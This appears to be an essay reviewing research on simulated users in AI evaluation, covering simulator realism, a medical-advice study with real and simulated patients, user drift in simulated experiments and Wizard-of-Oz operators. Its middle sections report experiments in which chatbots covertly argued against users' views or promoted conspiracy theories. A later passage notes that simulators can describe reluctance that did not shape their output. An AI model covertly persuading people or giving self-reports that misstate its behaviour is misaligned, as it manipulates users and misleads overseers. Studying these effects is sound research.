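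The comparison put RealUserSim at a disadvantage, because the researchers left out its examples to avoid revealing the conversation being replayed. Profiles of other people don't have this problem. With them, GPT-5.4 Mini's error in the success rate fell to 5 points, better than with no profile, but its error in the share of failures caused by the customer was still 38 points. Gemini's errors on the same two measures stayed at 31 and 63 points. CUE avoided most of this loss of accuracy, and with Gemini it was clearly better than no profile. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it made the customer more convincing but didn't make the results more accurate.

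Real conversations are a better source for a script than a researcher's imagination, but they don't resolve the conflict between playing a person and following a brief. Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always make a simulator hard to recognise, either. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed averages like these, but a classifier still ranked a simulated session as more artificial than a real one at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

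Training a model on real users' messages can make it worse at following the brief. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) counted empty turns, in which the user reveals nothing more about the task. These were 6.9 percent of real users' turns, but 18.6 to 50.5 percent for most of the specially trained simulators. The paper's own model, UserLM-2.0, came closest to the pattern of real conversations and still revealed 90 percent of the task by the end, so better training may reduce the conflict between sounding natural and staying on task.

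For safety tests, the choice of conversations may matter more than the method. Zhu and colleagues used a version of WildChat that contains only non-toxic conversations, so their profiles leave out many of the exchanges in which people are abusive or ask for something harmful. Their pool of users under 25 had 1,385 profiles, but the pool aged 55 and over had only 38, so an evaluator would have especially little material for simulating an angry older user.

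Distress may be especially hard to reproduce. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations with the same models and found differences in all six conversational behaviours it measured. Simulated users also varied less than real people did. This gap was widest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most but simulated users still behaved much alike. A single script for a distressed user would leave out most of that variety, even if researchers tested and reported it carefully.

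## What still requires real people

Kelley could interview his participants after a session because they remembered it and had their own opinions. A simulated user consists only of a prompt and a conversation. Better scripts can make the conversation more lifelike, but researchers still need real people to measure its effects on a person, such as whether it leaves them misinformed, too reliant on a chatbot or distressed.

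### Medical advice for real and simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated people on an outcome of this kind. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem and decide what to do about it. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and had agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering.

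Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. All participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, instructing it to act as if it had no medical knowledge and to use everyday language.

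| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

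The transcripts show two places where information got lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, well below their score when given the whole scenario, so people had often left out something important. People then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39 percent were right, so people did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

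In one pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Someone without medical training may not know that this matters.

The simulated patients lost much less of the chatbots' accuracy than real people did, choosing the right level of care about as often as the chatbots did alone. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. The 300 conversations therefore gave little more information than 30 would have. Bean and colleagues give a margin of error of 5.6 points for the simulated patients' choices, but a margin of about 18 points would be more realistic for predicting results on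 new scenarios.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. For level of care, a 10-point rise in simulated accuracy went with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in human accuracy. Some of this difference was unavoidable because the simulated scores were nearly all 0 or 100, while people's scores fell in between. For naming conditions, simulated and human accuracy were unrelated. Correcting the simulated average with a small human sample would therefore be little better than using the human sample alone.

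GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers tried only one prompt. A newer simulator might leave out more symptoms and overlook more good suggestions. But evaluators would have to tell it how many to overlook and which ones, which they can learn only from people. One participant apparently held back information on purpose to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right, and few evaluators would think to include that behavior in a simulator's instructions.

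A person's trust in a chatbot is another outcome of this kind. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had named relevant conditions less often. The other two chatbots had no such effect.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Beliefs can take longer than one conversation to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

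The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and his co-authors conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because participants in those experiments were assigned to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on its users.

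A simulation would have trouble reproducing this difference. If evaluators prompt the simulated user to discuss the policy, they recreate the open conversation. Otherwise, they have to decide how often the subject comes up in eight weeks, how carefully the user reads the replies and what else the user hears about the policy, and those choices would largely determine the result.

A simulator can state a belief at the end of a conversation, but it doesn't live through the following month, when a person might forget the argument or hear a better one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that when people were contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be almost four times as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert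 persuasion.

Researchers also have to measure people's beliefs directly, because their opinions of a conversation can be misleading. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, and people who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative. A benchmark based only on user ratings would have favoured the model that misled people.

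Using real people does not guarantee a realistic result. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI systems shifted people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that this ability has not carried over outside such studies. The eight-week experiment supports this claim, though it tested only one kind of covert persuasion on one subject.

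### When the treatment changes the simulated person

If researchers randomly assign people to one of two health coaches, each coach will get, on average, the same mix of athletes and people who rarely exercise. The researchers can then attribute a difference in satisfaction to the coaches. This works because a coach's first message can't change how athletic someone was beforehand.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users can change in this way. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man with two AI coaches. When one coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model starts to play a serious athlete. When the other speaks more generally, the model plays someone less active. The prompt specifies only the man's age and sex, so the model infers the rest from the conversation, which includes the treatment.

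The researchers trace this to the models' training text, in which people who discuss exercise in technical terms are more likely to be athletes. A model that has learned this association will reproduce it even when researchers have chosen the coach at random. Lin and colleagues call the change user drift. Unlike persona drift, which happens over the course of a conversation, user drift makes the people in one condition differ from those in the other.

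Some invented ratings show how much damage this can do. Athletes are harder to please here, but everyone prefers the technical coach by one point:

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from an athlete | 6 | 5 |
| Rating from a casual exerciser | 8 | 7 |
| Average if half the users are athletes | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Share of athletes after user drift | 80% | 20% |
| Average after user drift | 6.4 | 6.6 |

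The simulation favours the general coach, although every kind of user prefers the technical one. In Lin and colleagues' terms,

observed effect = true effect + selection bias

The observed effect is 6.4 − 6.6, or −0.2, and the true effect is 1.0, so the selection bias is −1.2.

In a real simulation, nobody knows the share of athletes. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the simulated user about something that the treatment should not be able to change, which they call a negative control outcome. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence another. They then measure how far apart the two sets of answers are:

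TVD = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|

TVD stands for total variation distance. P₁(z) and P₀(z) are the shares of simulated users who give answer z under each treatment. If researchers asked whether the man had entered a race in the year before the coaching, and all the athletes but no one else said yes, the distance would be ½(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. Even without drift, two sets of 30 answers to a yes-or-no question typically differ by about 0.1 if half the users would say yes.

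Lin and colleagues tried this with six models. In one experiment, simulated Americans read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, an AI recommender praised or criticised a book or film, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls included race, citizenship and political party. Most models' answers differed substantially between treatments, but two of the smaller models drifted very little in the film experiment. The researchers suspect that better models drift more because they are better at inferring what sort of person would be in the conversation.

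A suitable control question is hard to find. A chatbot's praise for a novel won't change a real person's race, but a simulator may also keep race constant while changing how much the person likes literary fiction. With more specific questions, the conversation might change even a real person's answer. For example, one control asked whether the user had heard of the book before, which a real person might answer differently after several messages about it. A small distance on a few questions therefore can't prove that the simulated groups match.

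Researchers can reduce drift by specifying more about the simulated person in advance. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users for further details under both treatments, pooled the answers, and picked one at random. They added it to the persona for both treatments and restarted the conversations. In the coaching example, this would make half of the simulated men in each group athletes. If the groups didn't differ in any other way, the technical coach would again lead by one point.

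This often worked, but the choice of details mattered. Adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased drift in several models, while adding details related to the treatment and outcome usually reduced it. GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved in the book and film experiments. The measured effect of the treatment also changed over the first few rounds before settling, so an evaluator who had stopped at age and sex would have reported a different result.

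Gui and Toubia (2023) warn in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that hiding an experiment's design from the model makes its prompt ambiguous. This complicates the case for blinding the player in an audit, because a player that isn't told which behaviour is being tested may infer what kind of user it is playing from whatever differs between conditions. Evaluators can still withhold the hypothesis, but they should describe the user's circumstances in more detail if they do.

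Checking that a simulator resembles people under ordinary conditions doesn't solve this problem either. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) summarises work by Li and Ji covering 59,508 participants and 11 interventions. Simulations that described people well did not necessarily predict how an intervention would change those people, and prompts that made the simulations more realistic did not reliably improve the predictions.

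Human experiments can also become unbalanced, usually because more people drop out of one group. Bean and colleagues lost 101 participants after assignment, but each of the four groups lost between 20 and 30, about what chance would produce. Their comparison of dropouts across groups resembles a negative control. But dropouts are recorded, while a simulated man who has become an athlete still has the same name, age and sex in the data.

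### The operator as a witness

A wizard can also tell researchers what went wrong. Software could have measured the uneven timing in Schlögl's studies, but only the wizard could report that she was pacing herself by reading each message in her head.

Wizards can report strain as well. Rea, Geiskkovitch and Young (2017), in *Wizard of Awwws*, wrote that their own experiments could affect wizards badly when the protocol required the wizards to antagonise, deceive or argue with participants. Ethics boards assess the risk to participants but generally not to the researchers running the study. Thunberg, Samuelsson-Gamboa and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz*, organised a workshop to collect researchers' first-person accounts of the role, and noted that the wizard's effect on results has not been studied enough.

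Strain on the wizard can affect a study's results as well as her welfare. Suppose a study compares a polite robot with a rude one, and the wizard hates insulting people. She may soften the insults without quite meaning to. If she tells the researchers how uncomfortable she was, they can check the recordings before concluding that people don't mind rude robots. But she can report only what she notices. The people who questioned Clever Hans could not have reported movements they didn't know they were making.

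Researchers can ask a wizard what she found confusing or unpleasant, and she can describe things that never reached the transcript, such as a remark she misheard or a button she nearly pressed. A simulator will answer the same question, but its account may contain little that researchers couldn't find in the transcript themselves. It can also write a convincing description of reluctance whether or not reluctance affected its messages.

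Lin and colleagues tested a simple kind of self-report by asking the simulated user, after each conversation about a book, to repeat the details in its persona. Gemma-4-31B remembered the most, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B the least. Yet those last two were the models that had drifted very little in the film experiment. A simulator that can recite its persona accurately may therefore still be playing a different person in each condition. Leins and colleagues described a similar gap between what models report about a persona and how they behave.

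Reports of confusion are more useful because researchers can test them. If a simulator reports that its brief was ambiguous, researchers can rewrite the brief and see whether the errors stop. To find out how far to trust such reports, they could give half of the simulated customers a brief with two different dates for the same flight, then ask all of them whether anything was unclear. If both halves complained equally often, the complaints would not help researchers identify faulty briefs.

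Reports of strain are harder to test this way. If a simulator reports that it was reluctant to make threats, researchers can check whether it also wrote milder ones. But the evidence would then be the milder threats, which a reader could have found without the report. Evaluators don't need to settle whether a model can feel strain to know that its account can't replace a human wizard's.

### The case for simulated people

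Human studies are slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released much newer models. Most of the delay came after data collection, which took less than eight weeks. A developer testing its own chatbot could act on the results without waiting for a journal. Participant payments were not the main expense. They came to about £2,900 for 1,298 people at £2.25 each, not counting the work of seven doctors and the research team.

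Small effects require much larger studies. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 13,600 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Accounting for people's initial opinions would reduce the number needed, but few developers could afford to run such a study for every model. An effect that small could still matter if hundreds of millions of people used the chatbot.

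Some studies would also be unethical to run with real people. Costello and colleagues could let a model argue for conspiracy theories partly because the harm was reversible, and they found that later corrections undid the effect. A correction could not undo the harm if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to attempt suicide. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, so nobody in the study was actually ill or frightened. Before a model is released, evaluators may be able to test the most dangerous conversations only on simulated people.

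Real participants can be unrepresentative too. Those in the medical study were English-speaking adults who had signed up to a research website, and they may have been more comfortable with computers than many patients. A simulator can play someone who would never join such a website, but evaluators would have little evidence that it played that person well.

Medical researchers still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates tools that advise patients how urgently they need care. GPT-5.2 was used for one of the tools, the simulated patient and the automated judge. Human evaluators also rated results from 40 scenarios. The researchers first screened each conversation for obvious malfunctions, checking that it made sense, stayed on task and produced output in the expected format. A simulated patient that described every symptom clearly at the start would have passed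 this screening.

Researchers can simulate part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes four conversations, scripted by doctors, that open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger later. The scripts test whether a chatbot asks the right questions before giving advice, and they need no participants because they measure only the chatbot's behaviour. They can't test whether a patient would recognise the right suggestion among several wrong ones. People in Bean and colleagues' study failed to recognise about half of the chatbots' correct answers.

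The ethical argument for simulation is also weaker than it looks, because real people will still use the chatbot after release. If a developer tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients, its first real patients will encounter whatever the tests missed, and they will be ill, alone and unaware that it has never been tested on people. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only once models succeed with those. A developer could test with simulated patients before that first stage, to find the worst advice before any volunteer sees it. The later stages have no safe equivalent for a chatbot that suicidal teenagers may use, so its developer would have to rely on simulations and clinicians' judgement before release and monitor real conversations closely afterwards.
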